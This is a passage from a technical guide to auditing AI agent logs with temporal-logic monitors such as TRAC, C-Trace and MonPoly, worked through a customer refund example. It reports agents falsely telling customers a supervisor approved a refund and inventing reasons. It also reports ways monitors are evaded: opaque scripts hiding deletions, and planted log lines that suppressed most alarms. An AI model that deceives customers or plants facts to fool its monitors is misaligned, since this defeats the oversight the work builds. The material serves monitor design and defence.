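VIGIL missed the violation in `secure_archive.py` because the deletion took place inside the script. The trace therefore contained no deletion event, and the rule about checking the archive before deleting never applied. Li and colleagues state that they assume complete recording of tool calls and can't observe what happens inside an opaque script.

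VIGIL's test results don't show how often the assumption fails. The test set excludes harmless runs whose traces lacked the evidence to judge the policy, and includes violating runs only if their traces showed both the broken duty and the events responsible. The result of 69 out of 72 therefore applies to runs with fairly good records. VIGIL would probably do worse where agents often work through scripts or people give approvals outside the trace.

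An auditor can test the assumption separately for each type of event. For approvals, the shop could compare a month of entries in the approval system with the approval events in its traces. For refunds, it could use a script to issue a small refund in a test environment and check whether a refund event appears. If a trace has no event of a type that failed the test, the monitor should treat whether one occurred as unknown and return "undecided" where the verdict depends on it.

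The auditor also needs to check rules that VIGIL reports as unsupported. Under VIGIL's formal definitions, a term that matches nothing in the run is false, so a refund without any approval violates A. But in a session without approvals, the translating model may find no approval action in the vocabulary and mark the rule as unsupported. If the auditor counted that as a pass, the audit would miss any unapproved refund in that session.

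### Two readings of the timeout

The five refund rules label the request in record 5 as failed, but the request timed out, so the payments service may have carried it out. To assume instead that both requests led to payments, the auditor would replace rules 3 and 4 with a single rule that creates a payout from every refund request. The program would then produce two "refund issued" events for order 512, totalling 280 euros.

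The ledger, the payments service's own list of refunds, can settle the question.

| What happened | Entries in the ledger | Refunds | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first request never arrived; the second led to a payment | One, from the time of record 7 or 8 | 1 | Satisfied |
| The first request led to a payment; the service recognised the second as a repeat | One, from the time of record 5 or 6 | 1 | Satisfied |
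| Both requests led to payments | Two | 2 | Violated |

The verdict on C changes because record 9 confirms only one payment. A and B are violated in every case, although two refunds would violate each of them twice.

If the auditor can't get the ledger, keeping both readings is better than choosing one. Fazzinga and colleagues do something similar for single records, with a program that can determine whether an interpretation holds in every valid reading of the trace or only in some. An auditor can apply the same idea to verdicts by running the monitor on both event traces. Here the audit would report violations of A and B, and list C as undecided because of the timeout.

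### Signs of bad grouping

Grouping errors rarely trigger an error message, so the auditor has to look for them. One sign is a record that belongs to no event. Fazzinga and colleagues' method rejects any interpretation that leaves a record unexplained. An agent's log will always contain some irrelevant records, so the shop should list the types it ignores and count any other records that belong to no event. The fall in fitness from 0.63 to 0.28 on the Dutch website shows how much a result can depend on the cases a program sets aside. A payout that rule 5 couldn't match to an order would be worth checking, because it might be a partial refund.

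Another sign is an event that starts but never ends. Fazzinga and colleagues also reject interpretations in which an activity is still open when the trace finishes. For an auditor, though, an open event may be a real finding. If the refund log had stopped after record 6, the outcome of the request would be unknown, and the shop would need to check whether the customer received the money. But many open events of one type suggest that the pattern specifies the wrong ending, perhaps because the payments service changed its response from "OK" to "accepted".

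The most informative check compares the events with the records of the system that the agent acted on. If the program finds 950 refunds in a month and the payments ledger lists 1,000 refunds by the agent, at least 50 are missing from the event traces. The auditor should match individual entries as well as totals, because a refund that the program counted twice can cancel out one that it missed. Entries can be matched by request number, or by amount, account and time if there are no numbers. An unmatched ledger entry points to a missing record or a gap in the patterns, while an unmatched event suggests a double-counted retry or a request that never led to a payment.

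## Labelling what is said in free text

The grouping program built the refund event in the refund session from log fields, including its order number and amount. Records 1, 4 and 9 are still free text, and a labelling function has to turn them into propositions before a monitor can check B and C.

Tool calls can also contain free text. If the payments service accepts a `reason` with each refund, the agent might enter "damaged on arrival, cleared with supervisor". The log stores this text in a field, but the agent wrote it just as it wrote record 4, so it is no better as evidence than that record.

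### What makes a sentence hard to label

The messages below are constructed. Each could appear in a session at the shop, and each causes a different problem for a labeller.

| Difficulty | Proposition | The agent writes | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Notice of the ten days | "Allow a week and a half." | The meaning is right, but neither "ten" nor "days" appears |
| Implication | Confirmation of the refund | "You can throw the broken one away now." | The customer may infer that the case is settled, but the agent has not mentioned money |
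| Earlier turns | Notice of the ten days | "Yes, that's right." | This counts only if the customer has just asked whether payment takes up to ten days |
| Vague predicate | Warm greeting | "Hi. Order number, please." | Careful readers may disagree |
| Possibly untrue statement | Supervisor's approval | "A supervisor has approved your refund." | The agent's words don't show that anyone approved it |

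Some automated fact-checking systems partly deal with references to earlier turns by *decontextualising* a sentence, which means rewriting it so that it makes sense alone. Record 9 would become "The agent told the customer that the refund of 140 euros for order 512 was on its way." *SoK* points out that resolving the references doesn't settle the quantities and periods that make a claim checkable. The rewritten sentence still doesn't specify whether the money has left the shop's account or when it will arrive. Whoever defines "confirmation" has to decide which of these details matter.

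Context doesn't help to decide whether a greeting is warm. The shop can replace the requirement with a more definite one, such as that the agent greets the customer by name before asking for anything. This is easier to check, but a cold message could pass. Or the shop can keep the word "warmly" and accept that the correct label is whatever its reviewers agree on.

### Claims and facts

Record 4 supports the label "claims approval" but not "approved". To distinguish these labels, the auditor decides which source can establish each proposition.

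| Proposition | Source that can establish it |
|---|---|
| `approval(s,o,a)` | The approval system |
| `refund(o,a)` | The payments service |
| `notice`, `confirmation(o,a)` | The agent's messages to the customer |
| `claims_approval(o)` | The agent's messages to the customer |

The agent gives the notice by telling the customer about the ten days, so its message is all the evidence the auditor needs. But only a supervisor can give an approval, whatever the agent writes.

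The safest way to enforce this is to leave `approval` off the list of labels that the labeller may attach to messages. Then the labeller can't create an approval even if it misreads record 4.

The claim is still worth labelling, because the shop probably also wants its agent to be honest with customers. It could add this rule:

`G ∀o (claims_approval(o) → O ∃s ∃a approval(s,o,a))`

It means that whenever the agent claims a supervisor has approved a refund for an order, a supervisor must already have approved it. The agent breaks this rule at record 4, before it sends any money. The session then has two separate findings, an unapproved refund and a false statement to the customer. The invented "urgent reasons" that Anand and colleagues observed in travel bookings are the same kind of claim.

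### One message or the whole conversation

Alamdari and colleagues write that, in the simplest case, a labelling function needs only the latest input and output. These are enough to find an account number in a message, but not to recognise record 9 as a confirmation.

In a session of 200 records, a labeller that rereads everything up to the current step reads 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 records, while one that sees one record at a time reads 200. To reduce the reading, the labeller can be given the new message, the last few messages and a list of the events so far, such as "refund of 140 euros for order 512". Its labels then depend on the records being grouped into events correctly. If the list wrongly contains two refunds, the labeller may label record 9 as confirming only one of them.

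An auditor also has records from after the step being labelled, and for some propositions the labeller should not see them. Suppose the agent writes after the refund, "As I mentioned, it takes up to ten days." A labeller with the complete log might take this as evidence that a vague earlier message was the notice, but B concerns what the agent had told the customer before the refund. The labelling function defined by Alamdari and colleagues avoids this problem because it receives only the inputs and outputs up to the step it labels.

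### Patterns, classifiers, language models and people

| Labeller | Suited to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern, such as a word list | Email addresses, order numbers, fixed phrases | Misses paraphrases and matches words inside other words |
| Trained classifier | Frequent categories with many labelled examples | Does worse when customers or products change |
| Language model | Paraphrase, implication and references to earlier turns | Gives a plausible label where the definition is unclear; may change with a new version |
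| Person | Borderline cases and the sample that tests the other labellers | Tires, and is too slow for thousands of sessions |

Anand and colleagues use a language model only for small tasks. For each tool output written in prose, the model picks one of a few labels listed in their specification, or none. After a distance check, for instance, the label only has to show whether the route is shorter than 500 kilometres. Before the first tool call, the model also turns the task description into structured data, such as the two cities and the class requested. Ordinary code then applies the rules. The open-weight models they tried struggled even with these tasks, but the small commercial model GPT-4.1 mini did them well enough. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, reached a similar level after training on labels that GPT-4.1 had produced in one domain, and it also worked in other domains. Labelling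 with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per test case.

These results may not carry over to the shop's messages. Anand and colleagues compared labellers by how often the agent then completed its task while following the manual, which is only an indirect measure of labelling errors. Their labeller also reads task descriptions and tool outputs, which are probably more uniform than a conversation with an annoyed customer.

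An auditor can combine the methods, for instance by using a pattern to choose which messages to send to a language model. This saves money, but later steps can't recover a message that the pattern rejected, so the pattern should match too many messages rather than too few.

### Defining and testing a label

Labelling begins with a written definition. For the notice in B, it might be "Before the refund, the agent tells the customer that the money can take up to ten days to arrive." The definition needs a list of borderline cases, and the shop decides these because it owns the requirement.

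| Message | Notice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow a week and a half." | Yes | The customer knows the longest wait |
| "This may take a week or so." | No | The customer may expect the money after seven days |
| "If we refund you, it can take up to ten days." | Yes | The customer learns the period before the refund |
| "You'll find payment times on our website." | No | The agent refers to the information without giving it |
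| The customer writes, "I know it takes ten days." | No | B requires the agent to tell the customer |

Two people then label the same sample of messages without consulting each other. Suppose they read 200 messages. Both mark the same 14 as notices, and each marks another 6 that the other doesn't. They agree on 188 of 200 messages, or 94%. Most of this agreement concerns messages that are obviously not notices, and two people who each marked 10% of the messages at random would agree almost as often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

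κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The 12 disputed messages are more useful than the number. The two readers go through them with the owner, add the decisions to the list of borderline cases, and label a fresh sample. If they still disagree, the requirement is probably unclear, and a better labelling program won't help.

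The auditor tests the automatic labeller only after that, against agreed labels on messages that were not used to write the definition or the labeller's instructions. Misses and false labels need separate figures, because overall accuracy can hide both. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are notices, and the labeller finds 45 of them but also marks 19 other messages. It has missed 10% of the notices and falsely labelled 2% of the other messages. Its overall accuracy is 97.6%, but a labeller that never marked anything would reach 95%.

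The labeller should be able to answer "unclear", just as some professional fact-checkers use a rating scale that ends in "uncheckable". It should also store the words each label is based on. *SoK* argues that a verdict needs a separate, checkable record of its grounds, because confident mistakes otherwise look exactly like correct answers. In the shop's case, a reviewer can then open a label and see the sentence that supports it.

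### Checking names against tool results

One check on what an agent writes needs no judgement about meaning. Elkoussy and Perez extract every file path, function name and other identifier from an agent's final answer and test whether each one occurs in the tool results. With ent(*a*) for the names in answer *a* and out(τ) for the names in the tool outputs of trace τ, the condition is:

∀e ∈ ent(a): e ∈ out(τ)

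The test used questions about where 16 open-source software projects define a particular function or class. Three models each answered 160 questions twice under each of two sets of instructions, which produced 1,917 valid traces. Although the paper describes the condition as covering tool outputs in general, the program counts only files that the agent opened, not paths that it only saw in a directory listing.

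In one run, the agent listed three directories of the plotting library matplotlib and said a function was in a file it had never opened. The function was in a different file, and the check correctly failed the answer. The same wrong answer would have passed if the agent had opened the file first, because the check only tests whether the agent saw the names it used, not whether its statement about them is true.

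Answers without names pass automatically, including refusals such as "I don't know". More answers passed under stricter instructions to answer only from files the models had read, but refusals made up 91.7% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B, 71.4% of those from Gemma 4 31B and 16.0% of those from Qwen3.5-9B.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the check with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the question, trace and answer and decided whether the tool results supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but the check passed 20.9% of answers and the model 6.4%, so they would agree on about 75% by chance, and Cohen's kappa is 0.09.

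Their percentages contradict their conclusion that the model accepts only answers that pass the check, though not all of them. The three figures are consistent only if the check and the model accepted the same answer in about 2.5% of traces, which means that about six in ten of the answers the model accepted had failed the check. Different definitions may partly explain this, since the model was told to accept evidence from any tool result, including the directory listings that the check ignores.

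For the shop, a similar check could catch an agent that confirms a refund of 410 euros when the tool results contain only 140. It would not flag record 4, because the sentence "A supervisor has approved your refund" contains no number or name to look up.

### C-Trace: labelling personal data

Kahani and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect verdicts in C-Trace, their monitor for four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). C-Trace divides a run into six kinds of event: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure. It then annotates each event *e* with C(*e*), the set of data categories in the event, such as email address or date of birth, and Π(*e*), the set of purposes the event serves, such as support or marketing.

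C-Trace takes the purposes mainly from a table that assigns a purpose to each tool, and adds any purpose named in the request. A program finds the data categories by searching messages and tool arguments for patterns. Every event eᵢ must then meet four conditions.

| Principle | Condition on event eᵢ | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | If eᵢ contains personal data for a purpose that needs consent, an earlier event is a consent to that purpose | A marketing email without consent |
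| Purpose limitation | The firm has declared every purpose in Π(eᵢ) | An export to an undeclared analytics system |
| Data minimisation | If eᵢ is a tool call, its purposes require every category in C(eᵢ) | A refund lookup that includes a date of birth |
| Right to erasure | If an earlier event is an erasure for a person, eᵢ doesn't disclose that person's identifier | A reply that repeats an erased customer's email address |

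C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own consent mechanism because a consent event permits later processing. If a chat message could create one, anybody could bypass the consent rule by claiming to have agreed. However, C-Trace does record an erasure when a user clearly asks for deletion. A mistake there is less dangerous because an erasure only adds restrictions.

The four test agents cover different legal grounds for processing data.

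| Case study | Task | Legal ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Online shop | Consent |
| Airline | Airline customer service | Consent |
| MedAgent | Access to patient records | Explicit consent for health data |
| FinAssist | Identity checks for new bank customers | Legal obligation |

Kahani and colleagues wrote FinAssist themselves and modelled the others on published agents. All four used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with instructions not to refuse requests, so that the results would reflect the monitor and not the model's caution. They tested each agent on 100 dialogues for each of the four types of violation, plus 100 harmless dialogues. In half of the harmless dialogues, the user did something that only looked suspicious, such as volunteering sensitive data. Without a monitor, the agents committed the intended violation in 50% to 100% of the dialogues about consent, 49% to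 73% of those about purpose, 42% to 90% of those about data minimisation, and 32% to 50% of those about erasure.

With exact extraction, where C-Trace uses undisturbed labels, it missed no violations and flagged no harmless dialogue. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the number of missed violations is zero by construction. A separate program checks for missed violations, but it uses the same event trace and policy as the monitor and applies much the same tests. The result shows that the rules work as intended if the labels are right. If the pattern search missed an address, the address would probably be missing from the scoring program's data too, and neither the monitor nor the scoring program would detect the omission.

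Session history made a clear difference. Microsoft's Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in text, flagged at most 2% of harmless dialogues but missed nearly all the consent violations. It examines one event at a time, so it can't detect whether a customer had already agreed to marketing.

#### Results with wrong labels

To simulate a poor labeller, Kahani and colleagues randomly deleted data categories from the monitor's view of each event, while the scoring program still received the complete labels. In a separate test, they added false categories to harmless dialogues. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four case studies.

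| Result | 10% noise | 25% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent violations let through | 5–10% | 12–28% | 37–53% |
| Purpose violations let through | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Data minimisation violations let through | 2–3% | 8–24% | 20–45% |
| Erasure violations let through | 0–12% | 12–33% | 16–60% |
| Harmless dialogues flagged | 0–16% | 0–24% | 0–54% |

The consent figures roughly follow the noise level, probably because a marketing email often contains only one data category, the email address. Without that label, the event seems to contain no personal data, so the consent rule doesn't apply to it. The purpose rule missed no violations because the noise didn't affect purposes, so this result doesn't show that purposes are easy to label. FinAssist had no false alarms at any noise level, perhaps because identity checks legitimately need most categories of data.

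Kahani and colleagues call 10% a realistic amount of noise, but they did not measure a real labeller's error rate on these dialogues. They recommend using a labeller that misses as little as possible and, for high-risk data, treating doubtful cases as if the data were present.

#### Where the requirement is ambiguous

As a further check, GPT-4o mini looked for violations in the transcripts using the text of the GDPR articles, without seeing C-Trace's rules. Overall, it agreed with the scoring program on 88% of the 251 violations the program had identified. It also flagged 4% of the harmless transcripts.

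| Principle | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Right to erasure | 100% |
| Data minimisation | 99% |
| Purpose limitation | 91% |
| Consent | 71% |

Some of the disagreement on consent may come from errors by GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. But it performed well on the other principles, and Kahani and colleagues attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent. Suppose the shop's agent writes, "Your refund is complete, and here's 10% off your next order." One reader could label this as support and another as marketing, without either misreading it. The firm has to decide such cases, with legal advice, before anyone can say which label is correct.

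### How wrong labels change the verdict on rule A

A refund above 100 euros triggers rule A, and a supervisor's earlier approval satisfies it. The effect of a wrong label depends on whether it concerns the refund or the approval.

| Fact | If the labeller misses it | If the labeller adds it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| A refund took place | Missed violation | False alarm |
| The amount was above 100 euros | Missed violation | False alarm |
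| Someone approved the refund | False alarm | Missed violation |
| The approver was a supervisor | False alarm | Missed violation |

Each error changes the verdict only if nothing else in the session decides it. For example, a false approval for order 498 does not affect the verdict on the refund of order 512, because the rule compares order numbers.

The table also indicates which way a labeller should be biased. For A, it should require less evidence to label a refund than to label an approval. Most of its errors will then be false alarms, which a reviewer can find by reading the flagged sessions, rather than missed violations, which are in sessions that nobody reads.

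#### Small error rates in long sessions

Suppose the shop forbids its agent to give legal advice. The rule is `G ¬legal_advice`, and the labeller falsely marks 1% of harmless steps as legal advice. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean session of 200 steps is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The rule would fire on about 87% of clean sessions, even though the labeller correctly labels 99% of harmless steps. To fire on fewer than 5% of clean sessions, the rule would need a labeller that mislabels at most about one harmless step in 3,900.

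No later step can undo a violation of a "never" rule, so if one false label triggers the rule, the verdict stays "violated" for the rest of the session. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a version of their monitor that restarts after each verdict. The auditor can then tell whether a rule was triggered once in 200 steps or forty times.

Requiring two labellers to agree would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses. If each labeller falsely marks 1% of harmless steps and their errors are independent, both mark only 1 in 10,000 of them, and the rule fires on about 2% of clean sessions. If each overlooks 10% of real legal advice, the pair overlooks 19%, because a miss by either one prevents the label.

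#### Errors that occur together

Labelling errors are rarely independent. At a false-label rate of 1%, a 200-step session averages two false labels, but the share of clean sessions with a false alarm depends on how those labels are spread across sessions.

| Spread of the false labels | Clean sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Two in every session, caused by a standard phrase | 100% |
| Independent | About 87% |
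| Twenty in each affected session, all about one product | 10% |

The calculation for two labellers also fails if both misunderstand the same phrase. If their false labels coincide completely, the second labeller removes no false alarms. Results from Alamdari and colleagues suggest that different models may share errors. They had six language models label events in three simulated environments. In two, most models were right 98% or 99% of the time. In the third, a delivery-planning task, all six models, including a small Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 77% and 79%. This narrow range suggests a common cause, such as an unclear definition or information missing from the text, though it doesn't prove that the models made the same mistakes. A labeller trained on another model's labels, like the one Anand and colleagues built, may also inherit that model's mistakes.

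The C-Trace experiment deleted each category independently, so a customer's address that appeared in several events could be detected in any of them. A real labeller might miss every address in an unfamiliar format. Violations involving those addresses would then go undetected in every session, even if the average error rate were low. The 12% figure at 10% noise is therefore not an upper limit for a working system.

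The auditor can find such errors by grouping false alarms by the words that caused them, since one misread phrase may account for hundreds. To find misses, the auditor must search unflagged sessions for groups that the labeller may handle badly, such as customers who write in another language. After correcting the definition or the labeller, the auditor needs to relabel the whole archive, because the same mistake may have affected verdicts in sessions that nobody reviewed.

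## Checking the event sequence against the rule

After labelling, the refund session is a short sequence of events, each listed with the propositions that are true at that point. The monitor then checks whether this sequence satisfies each rule. This step needs no further judgement about language or payments, so monitors that interpret the rules in the same way should return the same verdicts.

### Rewriting the rule after each event

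Alamdari and colleagues compute verdicts by *progression*. After each event, the monitor replaces the rule with a formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. If σᵢ is the set of propositions that hold at step *i*, then the trace from step *i* onwards satisfies a formula φ exactly when the trace from step *i* + 1 onwards satisfies prg(φ, σᵢ). The table shows how to compute prg for each kind of formula.

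| Formula | Result of progression |
|---|---|
| True, False | Unchanged |
| p | True if p is in σᵢ, otherwise False |
| ¬φ | ¬prg(φ) |
| φ ∧ ψ | prg(φ) ∧ prg(ψ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | prg(φ) ∨ prg(ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| φ U ψ | prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| G φ | prg(φ) ∧ G φ |
| F φ | prg(φ) ∨ F φ |

The last three clauses split a requirement into a part about the present and a part about the future. "Always φ" requires φ now and "always φ" from the next step. "Eventually φ" requires φ now, or "eventually φ" from the next step. The clause for W has the same form as the one for U.

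Alamdari and colleagues give the example `F (pickup ∧ X F putdown)`, which means the agent must pick something up and put it down at a later step. When the agent picks something up, the formula becomes `F putdown ∨ F (pickup ∧ X F putdown)`. The second half can only be true if a putdown follows, so the formula simplifies to `F putdown`.

None of these clauses covers O, the "once" operator in rules A and B. The auditor can switch to the forward-looking form, which for B is `¬refund W notice`, or have the monitor store one bit recording whether the agent has given the notice yet.

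### Rule C in the refund session

C stands for `G (refund → F confirmation)`. At the refund, `refund` is true and `confirmation` is false, so progression gives:

prg(C) = (¬True ∨ (False ∨ F confirmation)) ∧ C = F confirmation ∧ C

The agent must now provide a confirmation, and the original rule still applies to any later refund. The next table shows how the formula changes over the session.

| Event | Records | Proposition that matters for C | Remaining formula |
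|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reports damage | 1 | None | C |
| Agent looks up the order | 2–3 | None | C |
| Agent claims an approval | 4 | None | C |
| Agent issues the refund | 5–8 | `refund` | F confirmation ∧ C |
| Agent confirms the refund | 9 | `confirmation` | C |
| Session ends | 10 | None | C |

At record 9, `F confirmation` becomes True and drops out, which leaves the original rule.

If the agent had issued a second refund before record 9, the formula would have been `F confirmation ∧ F confirmation ∧ C`. The monitor removes the duplicate, so the propositional version of C accepts one confirmation for several refunds.

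B reaches a verdict sooner. At the refund, `notice` is false and so is `¬refund`, so `¬refund W notice` becomes False.

### What the end of the session means

C is back in its original form at record 10, but the formula is neither True nor False. Whether the agent complied depends on how the auditor treats the end of the trace.

Alamdari and colleagues use a three-valued semantics, which gives a definite verdict only when no continuation of the trace could overturn it. The continuations are infinite and can contain any events. After record 10, one continuation contains a further refund that the agent never confirms, and another contains no further refunds. C therefore never gets a definite verdict, even though the session has closed.

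AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, has a finite-trace semantics for completed runs, in which nothing follows the last step. For rules without X, an auditor can get the verdict under this semantics from the remaining formula. Any remaining G or W counts as true, because no later step can violate it, and any remaining F or U counts as false, because no later step can fulfil it. C begins with G, so the agent satisfied it.

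| Rule and trace | Three-valued verdict | Finite-trace verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, full session | Violated | Violated |
| B, full session | Violated | Violated |
| C, full session | Undecided | Satisfied |
| C, log ends after record 8 | Undecided | Violated |

The last row shows the risk of the finite-trace reading. If the log stops at record 8 because the session is still open or the logging software crashed, the agent may still confirm the refund or may already have done so. The auditor should use this reading only when a record marks the end of the trace, and otherwise report C as undecided.

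The shop also has to decide when a trace ends. If the agent sometimes confirms refunds by email the next morning, ending the trace with the chat session will produce false alarms. The auditor should instead collect all events about an order into one trace.

An audit report must therefore specify which semantics it uses. Otherwise, a shop that sees "undecided" for C in every session might think the audit failed, and a shop that sees "satisfied" might not realise that the verdict depends on the log being complete up to the close.

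### TRAC

Alamdari and colleagues built progression into an algorithm called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. It starts with the rule as its current formula and an empty witness, and repeats these steps for each input and output of the agent:

1. **Label.** The labelling function reads the history so far and returns the set of propositions that hold now.
2. **Progress.** The monitor rewrites the current formula using those propositions.
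3. **Witness.** If the formula has changed, the monitor adds the step number, the input, the output, the propositions and the new formula to the witness.
4. **Verdict.** The monitor reports "violated" if the formula is False, "satisfied" if it is True, and "not violated or satisfied yet" in all other cases, together with the witness.

For C, the witness contains the refund and the confirmation, the two events that changed the formula. For the forward-looking form of A, it contains only the refund. The missing approval isn't in the witness because an event that never happened can't change the formula. To show that an approval is missing, an auditor must also list the records the search covered.

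#### What the theorem guarantees

No continuation of a run can overturn TRAC's definite verdicts. This theorem, known as *soundness*, follows from the property of progression given above. At every step, the run satisfies the rule exactly when the rest of the run satisfies the current formula. Once that formula is False, no continuation can satisfy it.

The proof assumes perfect labels, so it gives no protection if the labeller marks record 4 as an approval.

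Soundness also doesn't guarantee that TRAC reaches a verdict as early as possible. Suppose one department of the shop forbids the agent from ever offering a voucher, and another requires it to offer one at some point. The combined rule is `G ¬voucher ∧ F voucher`. No run can satisfy it, so the three-valued verdict is "violated" from the start. But progression leaves the formula unchanged as long as the agent offers no voucher, so TRAC keeps reporting "undecided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that progression is incomplete in this way, and cite earlier work that found such cases rare in real specifications. The test traces for a rule should reveal most such contradictions, because no trace would pass.

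#### Counting repeated violations

Alamdari and colleagues use the restarting variant of TRAC to count repeated violations, such as five refunds without notice in one session. After each definite verdict, this variant restores the original rule and empties the witness.

Restarting can itself cause errors. If the agent gives the notice and then issues the refund, as B requires, the notice makes `¬refund W notice` True. The published variant then reports satisfaction and restores the rule. When the refund arrives, there has been no notice since the restart, so the monitor reports a violation that did not happen. For a rule of this form, the monitor should restart only after violations.

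Combining rules into one formula can hide a violation. For example, the monitor may check C together with a ban on legal advice. If the agent gives legal advice between a refund and its confirmation, the monitor restarts and loses its record that the refund still needs to be confirmed. If the agent then never confirms the refund, the audit misses that violation. Checking each rule separately avoids this.

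### Progression and automata

Most runtime monitors use an *automaton* instead. Before monitoring starts, a program translates the rule into a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each event. C needs only two states. The automaton starts in "nothing owed", moves to "confirmation owed" at a refund, and moves back at a confirmation. These states correspond to the two formulas in the progression table, `C` and `F confirmation ∧ C`.

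The automaton needs very little computation per event because it only looks up the next state, but the number of states can grow very quickly with the length of the rule. Progression doesn't require building an automaton in advance. However, the monitor has to simplify the formula after each step, or the formula may keep growing.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language-model agents for three reasons. Progression keeps each rule in its original form, so the monitor can identify which rule the agent broke. An auditor can add or remove a rule without rebuilding an automaton. People can read the remaining formula, so it can also be used to remind a running agent what it still has to do.

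The first two advantages matter mainly if the alternative is one large automaton for all the rules. An auditor who builds a small automaton for each rule can also name the broken rule and add new rules freely. The readable remainder helps in an audit because `F confirmation(512,140)` is easier to explain to the shop than "state 7". Automata handle contradictory rules better, because the standard construction for three-valued monitoring identifies states from which no continuation can succeed.

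### Monitoring a rule with variables

Neither method is enough by itself for the first-order version of A, which requires the approval to be for the same order and amount as the refund. AgentLTL replaces the variables in the formula with the values that occur in the finished trace and checks each resulting formula separately. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, which processes the log in order and stores the earlier facts that the rule may still need.

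MonPoly searches for violations, so the auditor gives it the rule in negated form. For A, this is:

`refund(o,a) ∧ a > 100 ∧ ¬O ∃s (approval(s,o,a) ∧ supervisor(s))`

The formula describes a refund of more than 100 euros where no supervisor approved that amount for that order at or before the step of the refund. The variables *o* and *a* are free, and the monitor outputs every pair of values that makes the formula true.

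#### What the monitor stores

To evaluate the part with O, the monitor keeps a table of every order–amount pair that a supervisor has approved so far. The constructed log below covers several sessions on one day.

| Time | Event | Stored approvals afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Supervisor approves 120 euros for order 498 | (498, 120) | None |
| 9:10 | Agent refunds 80 euros for order 505 | (498, 120) | None |
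| 9:20 | Agent refunds 120 euros for order 498 | (498, 120) | None |
| 9:30 | Agent refunds 140 euros for order 512 | (498, 120) | (512, 140) |

At each refund above 100 euros, the monitor looks for the same pair in the table. It finds (498, 120) at 9:20 but no match for (512, 140) at 9:30. The pair (498, 120) stays in the table after its refund, so this version of A accepts a second refund on the same approval.

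The table doesn't need the supervisor's name, because the rule only requires approval by some supervisor. An auditor who wants to name the approver in a report has to get the name from the log. The condition `supervisor(s)` must hold at the approval step, so the monitor also needs the person's role at that time.

#### Time limits

Without a time limit, the table grows with every new pair of order and amount that a supervisor approves. If approvals expire after 30 days, the auditor writes `O[0,30d]` instead of `O`. The monitor then stores the time of each approval and deletes entries older than 30 days, because no future refund can use them. If a supervisor approves the same pair again, the monitor needs only the later time, since that approval expires last.

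Kekatos and colleagues tested a similar case in the logs they wrote for their timed rules. Under one rule, consent expired after 24 hours, and MonPoly accepted a data export ten hours after the person renewed consent. Another rule limited how often an agent may operate a device. MonPoly reported a violation at the third action within six hours but accepted the same actions when they were more than six hours apart.

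#### Formulas that cannot be monitored

Some valid formulas have infinitely many answers. The formula `¬O approval(s,o,a)`, taken alone, would require the monitor to list every combination of person, order and amount that nobody has approved. Rule A avoids this because `refund(o,a)` limits the search to the pairs of order and amount in the logged refunds. Kekatos and colleagues describe the rules that MonPoly can process as the *safe-range* part of MFOTL, which excludes formulas with infinitely many answers. An auditor can often repair a rejected rule by adding a condition that ties each variable to a logged event.

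Operators that refer to future events cause a different problem. A violation of C is a refund that the agent never confirms, and a monitor reading an open-ended log cannot establish this because a confirmation could still arrive. With a one-hour limit, the monitor can report a violation once the log extends more than an hour past the refund without a confirmation. If the log stops 20 minutes after a refund that is still unconfirmed, the monitor cannot reach a verdict.

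For finished sessions, the auditor can turn C into a rule about the past by using the closing record:

`session_end ∧ (¬confirmation(o,a) S refund(o,a))`

The operator S means "since". The formula is true if the session ends and the agent has not confirmed the refund since issuing it. This gives C's finite-trace verdict. Kahani and colleagues rewrote their erasure rule in a similar way. The original forbids any mention of a person after that person's data has been erased, and the MonPoly version matches any mention of a person whose data was erased earlier.

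#### Facts planted by an attacker

A monitor treats every stored fact as true, so an attacker who can add facts to the log can change its verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues tested this on their payee and recipient rules, which raise an alarm only if the payee or recipient is unknown. They inserted one line, formatted as a directory entry, that named the attacker's account or address. The alarm disappeared in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs and 99% of the 203 flagged office runs.

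They then changed the rule to accept a payee or recipient as known only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent itself had issued. After that, the planted lines had no effect, and the rules flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as before. An attacker who can forge a lookup, or who controls the tool that answers it, could still evade the monitor.

### When several monitors agree

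An auditor can check the monitor by running a second one on the same labelled log. The four monitors that flagged the same 347 STAC chains are one example. Kahani and colleagues compared their Python monitor with MonPoly on 400 traces, and both reported the same violations at the same steps in every trace. They also wrote the policy in Rego, a language for access rules that an outside auditor can run with standard software. In a second comparison, the Rego version matched the Python monitor on all 720 traces.

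Matching verdicts are good evidence against programming errors in the monitors, but not against errors in the rule or the labels, which all the monitors share. If the shop had set the threshold in A at 1,000 euros by mistake, any number of monitors would pass the refund of 140 euros.

### Scores instead of verdicts

Elkoussy and Perez also calculate a *compliance score* between 0 and 1, partly because they use it as a reward when training models. Each constraint κᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the score is one minus the share of the total weight that belongs to violated constraints:

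score = 1 − (total weight of violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

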